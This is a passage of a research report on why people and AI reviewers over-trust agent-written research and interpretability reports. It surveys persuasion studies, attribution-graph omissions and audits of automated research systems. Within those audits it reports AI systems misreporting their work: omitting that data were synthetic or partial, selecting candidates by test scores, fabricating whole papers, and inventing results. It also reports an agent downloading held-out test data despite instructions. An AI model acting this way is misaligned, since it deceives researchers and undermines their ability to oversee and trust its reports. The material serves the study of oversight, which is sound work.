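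References can also help readers. In the 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, the 308 participants relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, presumably because they could look at the sources. But people do not always open them. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on at least one link in 31 to 35 per cent of cases, but people said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in 64 to 72 per cent. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. A reference to a file of patching results can reassure the reader of an interpretability report in the same way, even if nobody opens the file.

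### Brain scans and irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists began to study the persuasive effect of scientific decoration in neuroscience, where pictures of the brain had become common in the press. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation. Half of the explanations were good, and the other half only restated the finding. The researchers added a logically irrelevant phrase about brain scans or brain areas to some of the explanations.

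People with no training in neuroscience found the explanations more satisfying with the brain phrases, especially when the explanations were circular. Students in a neuroscience course reacted in much the same way. Experts did not, and they found the good explanations slightly less satisfying when they included the irrelevant phrases. The brain phrases also made the explanations longer, which could have confounded the results given the findings on length above, but later experiments by Weisberg and others found the effect even after accounting for length.

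In the same year, David McCabe and Alan Castel tested the effect of pictures in *Seeing Is Believing*. They wrote short news articles with faulty reasoning, including one that argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics use the same part of the brain. Some readers saw the article with a brain image, others with a bar chart, and others with no picture. Those who saw the brain image rated the reasoning higher. Many people have cited the result as proof that brain images make bad science convincing.

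The original finding that brain images make scientific claims more persuasive did not hold up well. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and combined the results with the original data. A brain image raised agreement by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and the true effect may be zero. In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that superfluous neuroscience in the text made explanations more appealing, but adding a brain image made no further difference.

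The verbal effect thus survived, while the effect of pictures mostly disappeared. This suggests that in an interpretability report, a line such as "patching shows that the head is specialised" may impress a non-specialist more than an attractive picture does, even if the patching has no bearing on the claim. The expert results offer some hope that specialists would notice. But Weisberg's experts were judging short explanations in which the flaw was visible, and in an agent's report it may not be.

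The replications also do not show that diagrams in interpretability are harmless. A reader can ignore a brain scan beside a news article and still follow the argument. But a circuit diagram often presents the argument itself, showing which components matter and what influences what, so an error or omission in the diagram becomes an error in what the reader believes.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

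In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" leads to a group of features for Texas, which combines with a group for capitals to produce "Austin". The diagram is easy to read because the software and the researchers removed a lot of detail in several steps.

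1. Wherever the approximate copy of the MLP blocks falls short of the original, the software adds an error term to make up the difference. An error term influences later parts of the graph, but it has no label and no arrows leading into it, so nobody can read from the graph what it represents or what caused it.
2. The software keeps the attention patterns fixed as they were on that prompt. The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but it does not explain why the attention heads looked at "Dallas". Anthropic researchers extended the method to cover part of this later in 2025.
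3. A pruning algorithm deletes nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically removes about nine nodes out of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
4. People look at the remaining features, decide which ones belong together, and give each group a name such as "Texas". Two researchers could group them differently, and a name can hide features that don't quite fit.

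In a hypothetical case where a fifth of the influence on the output passes through error terms and pruning drops a fifth of the rest, the remaining graph accounts for 64 per cent of the influence (0.8 × 0.8). A simplified diagram of labelled boxes usually doesn't show that the other 36 per cent is missing, so it looks as complete as one that accounts for 95 per cent.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" was their own judgement, and newer methods may do better. They also tested the successful diagrams by intervening on the model. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention gives readers much more reason to trust the arrow from those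 features to the answer than the drawing alone would.

Human researchers could choose to show readers the quarter of prompts where the method worked. An agent told to explain a particular prompt has no such choice, and it may draw a tidy diagram whether or not the method worked. If the method also worked for a quarter of the agent's prompts, about ten of every 40 diagrams would satisfy the people who invented it. Because the diagrams look alike, readers would need each report to give the share of influence in error terms and list the interventions for each arrow to find those ten.

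### Example panels and charts that misled specialists

Researchers usually name a neuron or feature by looking at its top-activating examples, the pieces of text in which it was most active. If ten of these examples all mention dates of birth, the label seems obvious. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google found that such examples can mislead. They labelled neurons in BERT, an older Google language model, using the top sentences from one collection of text, then looked at the same neurons' top sentences in other collections, including Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books. The top sentences from each collection often had a clear theme, but the theme differed between collections.

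Part of the reason is that a collection contains only certain kinds of sentences. If a neuron responds to a mixture of properties, the Quora sentences with the most extreme activations will share whatever feature of Quora questions comes closest to that mixture, and the sentences with the most extreme activations in a novel will share a different feature. A label based on either panel would be wrong, and a reader would have no reason to suspect this from the panel alone.

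The panels also show very little of a neuron's activity. If a neuron is active in 1 per cent of a million sentences, a panel of ten shows only ten of those 10,000 sentences, all from the extreme end. A reader would learn more from ten sentences drawn at random from across the range of activity, though the panel would look messier. An agent that chooses its own examples has even more freedom, because it can stop once they agree with its hypothesis. It could easily fill a panel with ten perfect cases of the "previous-token head", even though that head gave the previous word its highest attention in only 42 per cent of samples.

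In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how people who use interpretability tools at work use the charts. They watched 11 data scientists explore a dataset and a model with two popular tools, which chart how much each variable contributes to a prediction, and then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had deliberately put problems into the data. For example, they had filled in missing ages with the average age, 38, which produced an odd spike in a chart.

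Many of the participants trusted the charts too much, and few could describe accurately what they showed. Some noticed something strange and used the charts to explain it away when they should have looked for a fault. The study had no group without charts, so it cannot show whether participants would have done better with tables or with nothing. But they were professionals using standard tools, so they are closer to interpretability researchers than the online workers in most of the experiments on wording are.

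Nobody seems to have tested whether diagrams change what people accept in agent-written interpretability reports. In the nearest result, adding figures to manuscripts lowered the rate at which language-model reviewers detected errors. A proper test would give specialists the same wrong claim with a simplified diagram, the unpruned graph including its error terms, or no picture. The simplified diagram could make specialists more or less likely to accept the claim. It hides what the method failed to explain, but it also commits the agent to specific arrows, each of which a specialist can test with a single intervention.

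## What reviewers miss when they see only the manuscript

A specialist can test an arrow in a circuit diagram by intervening on the model, but journal and conference reviewers rarely run anything. They usually judge a finished manuscript by reading it. Reading can reveal that a conclusion contradicts a table, but it may not reveal that the agent never ran an experiment, ran it differently than described, or ran many versions and wrote up the one that worked.

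### Why sound and unsound work can read the same

Reading a manuscript helps a reviewer catch unsound work only if such work tends to read differently from sound work. If agents describe invented experiments as tidily as real ones, even a careful reviewer cannot tell from a tidy account whether the experiment took place.

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for flaws that don't appear in the finished paper. They tested two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write them up, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's AI Scientist v2. The systems had to predict whether a hidden rule accepted a sequence of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that no model could know it from training. In one test, they secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data, so no honest method should score much above 80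 or 70 per cent respectively.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* found no sign that AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had trained on the test data. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data or generated new data, and did not always mention this in the paper. According to the study's 2025 preprint, AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97 per cent in a fourth, all on partial or synthetic data. In one run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset, which according to its log would make training or prototyping faster, and reported 66 per cent accuracy. A reviewer might well question a perfect score, but 66 per cent is unremarkable, and the paper did not disclose that the data were synthetic.

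Selective reporting is just as hard to see. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and choose the best to develop or report. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores when choosing, as it should, would have made the same choices as before. After the change, AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49 per cent of trials, up from zero. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A paper about the chosen candidate would show its good test score, but a reviewer would not know that the system had used that score to choose it.

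The same thing can happen with circuits. Suppose an agent tests 20 attention heads that do nothing for a task, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent reports only a head that passed, the reader sees a test with a 5 per cent error rate. Human researchers do this too, as Luo and colleagues point out, but an agent can make far more attempts in an afternoon.

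### Three machine-written papers and their human reviewers

The best-known test with human reviewers took place at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist, with the organisers' consent, and report the results in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

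The test shows that human reviewers can find a machine-written paper good enough for a workshop even when they know some submissions are machine-written. But the workshop was easy to get into, accepting 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. At a 70 per cent acceptance rate, three average submissions would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and two acceptances would have been typical. One out of three is therefore no sign that good writing won the reviewers over. The team's own researchers also thought that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's, so they agreed with the reviewers on the accepted paper.

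We cannot tell from the test how many errors the reviewers missed, because nobody counted the errors in the papers beforehand. The team also filtered the system's output at every stage and chose the three papers partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Reviewers who see only the manuscript cannot make that check, so the papers most likely to mislead them may never have reached the workshop.

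Such papers are not rare in unfiltered output. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent evaluation by Joeran Beel and colleagues of an earlier version of the AI Scientist. Five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and four of its seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report what workshop reviewers criticised in an accepted paper by AI Scientist v2 and what the system's developers found wrong with it. The paper tested whether a neural network gets better at combining familiar parts in new ways if training penalises large jumps between its successive internal states. The penalty did not help, which suited a workshop about ideas that fail. The reviewers considered the paper technically sound but wanted a better justification for the method. The developers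 also found that the paper did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, that its datasets might overlap, and that some figure captions were inaccurate.

The reviewers could have found the unclear method and the wrong captions by reading. An overlap between datasets is much harder to find without the data, and it matters because a model may do well on test examples only because it saw them in training. The reviewers seem to have missed these problems, but this is a single paper, and a reviewer may notice a bad caption without mentioning it.

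### AI reviewers and invented papers

Tests of AI reviewers are larger, and some measure wrong acceptances. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers without running any experiments. For each topic, the model invented results, presented them in figures and tables, and wrote a complete paper around them. The researchers also gave it ways to make the work look convincing, such as exaggerating the improvement over earlier methods or making the presentation flawless.

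Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1), which could not run code, then reviewed the papers. To set realistic acceptance thresholds, the researchers had the same models review 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. One of the two thresholds was the score at which the models would accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did.

The AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the invented papers, depending on how the papers were written. All of them should have been rejected. The papers were meant to deceive, whereas an agent that makes an honest mistake does not choose its wording to hide it. Training on human approval could still push its reports in that direction. No human reviewer read the invented papers, so the figure is not an estimate of what a real conference would accept.

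The AI reviewers often raised concerns about integrity in their comments but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues used only the overall score to decide on a paper, so a warning in the comments made no difference unless the reviewer also lowered the score. Telling the models to look for fabrication improved the results only slightly, and the models were barely better than chance at identifying invented papers. A researcher who has a language model review an agent's report and reads only its verdict could therefore miss a warning the model gave.

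AI reviewers can also be more lenient than people without being any worse at ranking papers. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer to score the AI Scientist's output and compared it with a 2021 experiment that measured how consistently human reviewers judged papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Both had a balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, of 66 per cent, so Lu and colleagues concluded that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. However, the automated and human reviewers had very different error rates on accepted papers and on rejected ones.

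| | Accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted | Rejected papers that the reviewer accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 31 |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 31 |

The automated reviewer accepts three times as large a share of the papers that a conference turned down, which matters for anyone who uses a model to screen reports. However, the two rows come from different conferences, and conferences reject many sound papers, so accepting a rejected paper does not necessarily mean accepting a wrong claim.

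### Errors that a careful reader could have found

An invented paper may contain no contradictions, leaving even an excellent reviewer to guess. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave AI reviewers a fairer task. He put 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026 and kept the evidence against the errors in each manuscript. In his examples, a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results becomes 2.5 times in the abstract, or accuracy "degrades" with depth although the tables show that it improves. A few errors contradicted only a figure. Two open-weight models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, produced 9,900 reviews of the altered manuscripts, their 55 originals and 110 other unaltered manuscripts.

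The model wrote some reviews with an ordinary instruction to review the paper. For others, an added instruction told it to verify the paper by comparing the numbers in the abstract with the results, and statements about figures with the figures.

| Share of errors found | Ordinary instruction | Instruction to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
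| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| All reviews | 12.1% | 22.2% |

Manuscripts averaged 2.6 errors, so at the overall rates three ordinary reviews together found about one error, and three reviews with the instruction to verify found fewer than two. Detection varied greatly with the type of error. Under the ordinary instruction, Pixtral found about 70 per cent of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which a reviewer can spot within one sentence. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, which require a comparison between two parts of the paper. A reviewer would also need such a comparison to see that the verdict on the Mary-and-John circuit contradicted the circuit's own score.

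Adding figures made the models' reviews worse. The odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times as high with the text alone, yet the models gave higher scores when they also saw the figures, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of ten for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. The figures may have drawn attention away from the text or made the papers look more complete, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received, although it had been instructed to write "not assessable" in that case. A comment about a diagram in an AI review is therefore poor evidence that the model looked at the diagram.

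The scores were of little use. Both models, working from the text alone, gave every group of papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2, including the groups that human reviewers had rated 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 on average. No people searched for the 145 errors, so the audit does not show whether human reviewers would have found more of them.

Both models are also old by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may do better at comparing a sentence with a table. Pixtral both proposed the errors and decided whether each review had found them, which could have biased the count. Alharbi checked 63 of these decisions and agreed with 92 per cent.

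### An AI auditor that had only the paper

Luo and colleagues measured how well a reviewer can detect the hidden flaws in the two research systems' work. They used a language model as the auditor and did not test human auditors. Half of the projects had a flaw, and the model had to judge whether each one did. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time when it saw only the manuscript, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 81.5 per cent when it also saw the logs, intermediate outputs and code.

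The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.42 for manuscripts alone, which combines the share of flaws the auditor found with the share of its alarms that were right. If both figures cover the whole set, they imply that the auditor missed roughly two-thirds of the flawed projects and raised an alarm about roughly a quarter of the sound ones.

The preprint contains an earlier version of the audit, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the auditor and reached 51.4 per cent accuracy when given only the manuscript. It breaks the results down by type of flaw, with 100 flawed and 100 sound projects for each type.

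| Earlier audit, manuscript only | Sound projects passed | Flawed projects passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 48% | 33% | 15 |
| Test data used in training | 44% | 53% | −9 |
| Misleading choice of metric | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| Selection by test results | 75% | 68% | 7 |

The auditor did best on the choice of datasets, which a paper normally names. Reading the manuscript did not help it detect whether a system had trained on its test data, and it passed slightly more of the flawed projects than of the sound ones.

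Part of this result follows from how the researchers made the flawed examples. Neither system had trained on test data, so they created the flaw by editing the code and logs. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, an auditor who read only the paper had nothing to find, so a result near 50 per cent was inevitable. The audit is good evidence that the artifacts contain information the manuscript lacks, but weaker evidence about how often reviewers of ordinary submissions miss a flaw.

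Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, object that the preprint covered only early systems without modern coding agents. Better agents may well make fewer of these errors, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to see in the text. Interpretability agents built on newer models have also left subsampled data out of their reports.

### The same papers judged by people and AI models

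Human and AI reviewers judged the same machine-written papers at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 for research with an AI system as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.

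| | Average score for all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A distance of 2.73 is more than half the scale, so Gemini's scores were nearly useless for predicting what the expert would think. The smaller distances are harder to interpret, because a model that gave every paper the same middling score could also come fairly close to the experts, and Bianchi and colleagues do not report how closely the AI and human scores correlated. Their experts also saw only papers that the AI reviewers had rated favorably on average, so the comparison cannot show whether the models rejected work that people would have valued.

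The AI reviewers caught real problems. In one submission, all three reported that the abstract did not match the content, and one also reported that the paper named two different genes as its top biomarker. In another, a model flagged that R² (the share of variation that a model explains) was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. The organisers' separate reference checker flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. A reader can find each of these problems by reading the manuscript or searching the web.

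Gemini called a paper about generating human-like text "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert noticed that the paper did not present a complete analysis of its three datasets, and suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the positive results. The expert could not tell which was true from the manuscript alone.

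## What reviewers find when they also get the code and logs

The expert at Agents4Science could probably have told from the project's files whether the experiments were finished. A research agent produces code and logs anyway, so giving them to reviewers takes little extra work, but reviewers still have to find the few relevant lines in the time they have.

### One hour with a machine-written paper

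In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much reviewers find in code and logs, with and without help. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent, built mainly at Stanford, that saves every query, result and version of its code in an ordered record. Scientists can ask an "audit agent", a language model that searches this record, where a number came from or what the code does.

The paper under review was machine-written and described five rounds of autonomous work on predicting how mutations change proteins. The team had language models propose 75 errors that misstated something in the code or logs. They dropped those a model had rated easy to find, then duplicates and errors nobody could plausibly find in an hour, and inserted the remaining 36. Eight participants then each had a self-timed hour to look for mistakes as they would in a conference review.

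The researchers randomly assigned four people to each of two groups. One group had the paper and the code, and could search the code by keyword but not use AI tools. The other had the paper, the code, the full record and an audit agent that could read the files but not change or rerun anything.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors found per person (of 36) | 0.25 | 3.50 |
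| Findings reported by the whole group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Other findings | 20 | 19 |

The four people who had only the paper and the code spent about four hours in total and found one inserted error. They also reported 20 other problems, some of which may be real mistakes in the paper. But having the code barely helped them see where the text misdescribed it.

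The assisted reviewers did much better but still missed most of the errors. On average, each found 3.50 of the 36, or about 10 per cent. Together, the four of them found at most 14 different errors, so the group missed at least 22.

Queen and colleagues report in their abstract that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many errors as those reviewing by hand. The group reviewing by hand found only one error, and a second would have halved the ratio. Eight people can also be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways. Even if every assisted reviewer had outscored every unassisted one, chance alone would separate the groups completely, in one direction or the other, about 3 per cent of the time.

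The larger problem is that the assisted group had both the research record and an AI system to search it, while the other group had neither. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent might have done nearly as well as the assisted group, which would suggest that the benefit came from AI help and not from record-keeping. Some of the inserted errors may also have been detectable only from the logs, which the unassisted group never saw. Removing the easy errors probably widened the gap too, because a person can catch many of those by reading the paper.

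The developers of the system also chose the errors and ran the study, but they took care over the scoring. A language model compared each finding with the list of inserted errors five times and was not told which group the finding came from. It gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled the doubtful cases by hand.

An audit agent also writes fluent text, so a reviewer may come to rely on the agent instead of the report. One session shows that this is avoidable. The agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent then distinguished the two quantities and withdrew its claim. The study counted the errors participants found but not the false alarms they passed on, so it is unclear how often they pushed back like this.

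### Checking the same claims with and without the record

The team also ran the test with a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, in place of people. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the work look better, by raising a number, deleting a stated limitation or describing a validation that never happened. The model then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

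They scored the auditor with F1, as in the audit of manuscripts. If precision is the share of its alarms that were right, and recall is the share of altered claims that it caught, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor scores 1 only by flagging every altered claim and nothing else. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.268 with the report alone and 0.965 with the research record. The higher score corresponds to catching about 24 of the 25 altered claims with about one false alarm.

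The fall from 0.965 to 0.268 shows that the evidence against these claims was in the record and hardly at all in the text, much as in the audit of manuscripts without their logs. It doesn't show that the auditor was fooled. Only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and an auditor with no evidence would sensibly call most claims uncertain. That is probably why it scored below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims. A score of 0.268 means it caught four or five of the 25 misrepresented claims, whether nearly all of its alarms were right or only half.

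A record of the work is not enough if it is disorganised. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the files of two other research systems and got lower scores, especially with smaller auditing models. One was Kosmos, a commercial system that delivers its work as dozens of notebooks and transcripts. In its report, the share of the data with measurements in one colour band had been raised from 44.3 to 58.7 per cent. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value.

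All three audits of a general coding agent's files missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The files contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments. The developers had an interest in showing that their format was easier to audit. The altered claims also varied in difficulty across the three systems, although DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the developers adjusted for this.

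These audits mostly test whether a report matches its record, which doesn't establish that the experiment supports the conclusion. In the same project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of one another, for a study of immune cells. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as one family. A write-up could have described this step accurately and matched the code. A later audit exposed the method, but a reviewer needs some biology to know that the grouping makes no sense and that it undermined the whole round of work. Similarly, an interpretability agent could faithfully report an ablation that could not have tested the claim.

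The record also showed a fault that nobody had planted. During the autonomous run on proteins, the system had downloaded the held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. A reader of the finished paper would have seen only a good score, but an audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team then returned to an earlier state, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds.

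### Reviewers who were told to be suspicious

A much larger group has reviewed machine-written papers with access to the artifacts. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Analemma that chose its own topics in AI research, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The team selected 88 experienced reviewers, mostly PhD students, from 583 volunteers, and 55 of those selected wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers.

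The reviewers knew that the papers were machine-written and were told not to assume good faith. They had each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and had to check its claims against them for problems such as invented results, nonexistent references and methods missing from the code. They rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 overall, where 6 is the mark for acceptance, and scored three aspects of it from 1 to 4.

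| | Average score (1–4) | Correlation with the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 2.46 | 0.451 |
| Soundness | 2.15 | 0.652 |
| Contribution | 2.00 | 0.743 |

These reviewers liked the presentation best but still rejected most of the papers, so polish alone did not win them over. The average rating was 3.17, only 17.7 per cent of reviews reached 6, and none went higher. Presentation was also the score least correlated with the overall rating. Squaring the correlations suggests that presentation accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the variation in ratings and contribution for roughly 55 per cent, though the three scores overlap.

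An AI model sorted the reviewers' written comments into categories, and 92.9 per cent of reviews criticised the experiments or the evaluation. These included all 50 reviews that gave a paper a 6, so even the reviewers who would have accepted a paper had noticed that its evidence was weak.

There is good evidence that polished writing did not win over the reviewers in this setting, but it does not generalize far. One system wrote all the papers, so they probably varied less in polish than a mixed set of reports would, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Clear writing could also have raised the soundness scores, in which case the table would count part of its influence under soundness. Most importantly, these reviewers had a form with instructions to look for fabrication. A researcher who wants an answer from a report they commissioned from their own agent may not be looking for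 it.

### Why the reviews cannot show what got through

Reviewers recorded an integrity problem in 47 of the 282 reviews, or 16.7 per cent. Those 47 reviews covered 39 of the 140 papers. Nobody had inserted errors into the FARS papers, so there is no list of known errors to compare these flags with, and the number of problems reviewers missed is unknown. The same rate would arise if a sixth of the papers had a problem and reviewers always noticed it, or if five-sixths did and reviewers noticed it a fifth of the time.

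Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that their audit "reliably" catches the most serious failures. Their evidence is that reviewers who described such a failure usually also recorded it as a violation. For example, 16 of the 21 reviews that described fabricated results recorded a violation. This measures how seriously reviewers took the problems they noticed, but not how many they missed.

Comparing reviewers who read the same paper would be more useful, and the published totals allow a rough comparison. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer, although 95 papers had two or three reviews. Some of the flagged papers had only one reviewer, so reviewers of the same paper may have agreed more often than it appears. But in one case the researchers describe, a paper on adapting a model's attention layers received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and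 only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about the artifacts, so either that reviewer was mistaken or the other two missed something.

The flags were also concentrated in the reviews with the lowest ratings.

| Overall rating | Reviews with an integrity flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 23 |
| 2 | 27 of 121 |
| 4 | 9 of 88 |
| 6 | 1 of 50 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. That is plausible, and a reviewer who finds an invented number will naturally lower the score. But the same table would appear if reviewers stopped looking for violations sooner in papers they liked, which would be the kind of overreliance this report is about. Reviewers were also less confident when they gave a 6 (3.46 out of 5) than when they gave a 0 (4.30), so some may have been giving the higher-scored papers the benefit of the doubt.

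How hard the reviewers looked is uncertain. Each had asked for several papers or been given the chance to claim them, and 74.5 per cent of the reviews reported using a language model, mostly to polish the language and summarise. Two of the named reviewers also belong to the team that built FARS. The DiscoveryAgent result is another reason for caution, because people who had the code but no AI help found almost none of the inserted errors in an hour. FARS reviewers had more material and a list of things to look for, which probably helped, as it did the human judges of interpretability reports who worked from a checklist for over two hours per output.

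### Two papers that were hard to read

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that research agents wrote poorly in two long runs, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. They asked researchers with unpublished conference submissions for the question behind each paper, gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and had those researchers grade the result. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they were about as well prepared as a reviewer can be.

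Both questions are close to interpretability. The first was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that uses a tabular-data model's internal signals to detect when its accuracy has dropped.

| | Personas | Tabular model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
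| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged" and said this often obscured what the agent had done and found. Viet Nguyen complained that he could not quickly separate what was important from the noise in the other paper. The first versions were so hard to follow that the team had told the agents to rewrite them for readability before these reviews.

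The hedging seems to have been a by-product of review. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. An agent that received a serious objection usually kept its experiments and narrowed the claim or added a caveat. After many rounds of this, the personas paper contained what an AI reviewer called "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". It also had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15.

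Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents were therefore fairly honest about the details in their papers but communicated them badly. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the agent that wrote "strongly supports" above a score of −4.2 per cent.

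Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an agent had written them, and they had preferred answers to the questions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. A rerun of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool produced a draft with misformatted figures and no appendices, so more than one model had problems. Newer models may do better.

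Agent-written reports are not always easy to read. In FARS, presentation was the strongest of the three scores, but 2.46 is slightly below the middle of a scale from 1 to 4. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, but a document made of smooth sentences can still leave a reader unsure which result matters. Agents can probably write a short report on a narrow question, such as a description of one attention head, more clearly than a nine-page paper after a dozen rounds of revision. Overreliance through fluency is a risk only for the reports that are readable.

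### Whether people check unreadable reports less

Bad writing could make researchers less likely to check a report, because checking takes longer and finds fewer errors. In the earlier example, a one-hour check was worthwhile if more than 12.5 per cent of claims were wrong. Suppose a badly written report adds an hour of working out what the agent did, and the reader then finds only 60 per cent of errors instead of 80. Checking is now worthwhile only if more than a third of the claims are wrong. A researcher who expects 20 per cent to be wrong would check a clear report but not a badly written one.

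Someone can skip the check without accepting the claim. Africa and Nguyen rejected the papers, as conference reviewers do when a paper fails to make its case. A researcher with no other source for an answer may behave differently. None of these three studies compared how carefully people check readable and unreadable reports, so they leave open whether readability makes human readers check more or less carefully.

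The study by Wen and colleagues suggests that reviewers may also miss errors when programs are hard to read. The same may be true of machine readers. In the audits of Kosmos and the coding agent, the auditor missed altered claims when the true value was buried in a badly organised record.

Constant hedging may also lead readers to dismiss good findings along with bad ones. The agent in the personas study found that training a model narrowly on a misaligned style of speech did not make it misaligned more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues describe this result as potentially interesting, but a reader who gave up on the prose would have missed it.

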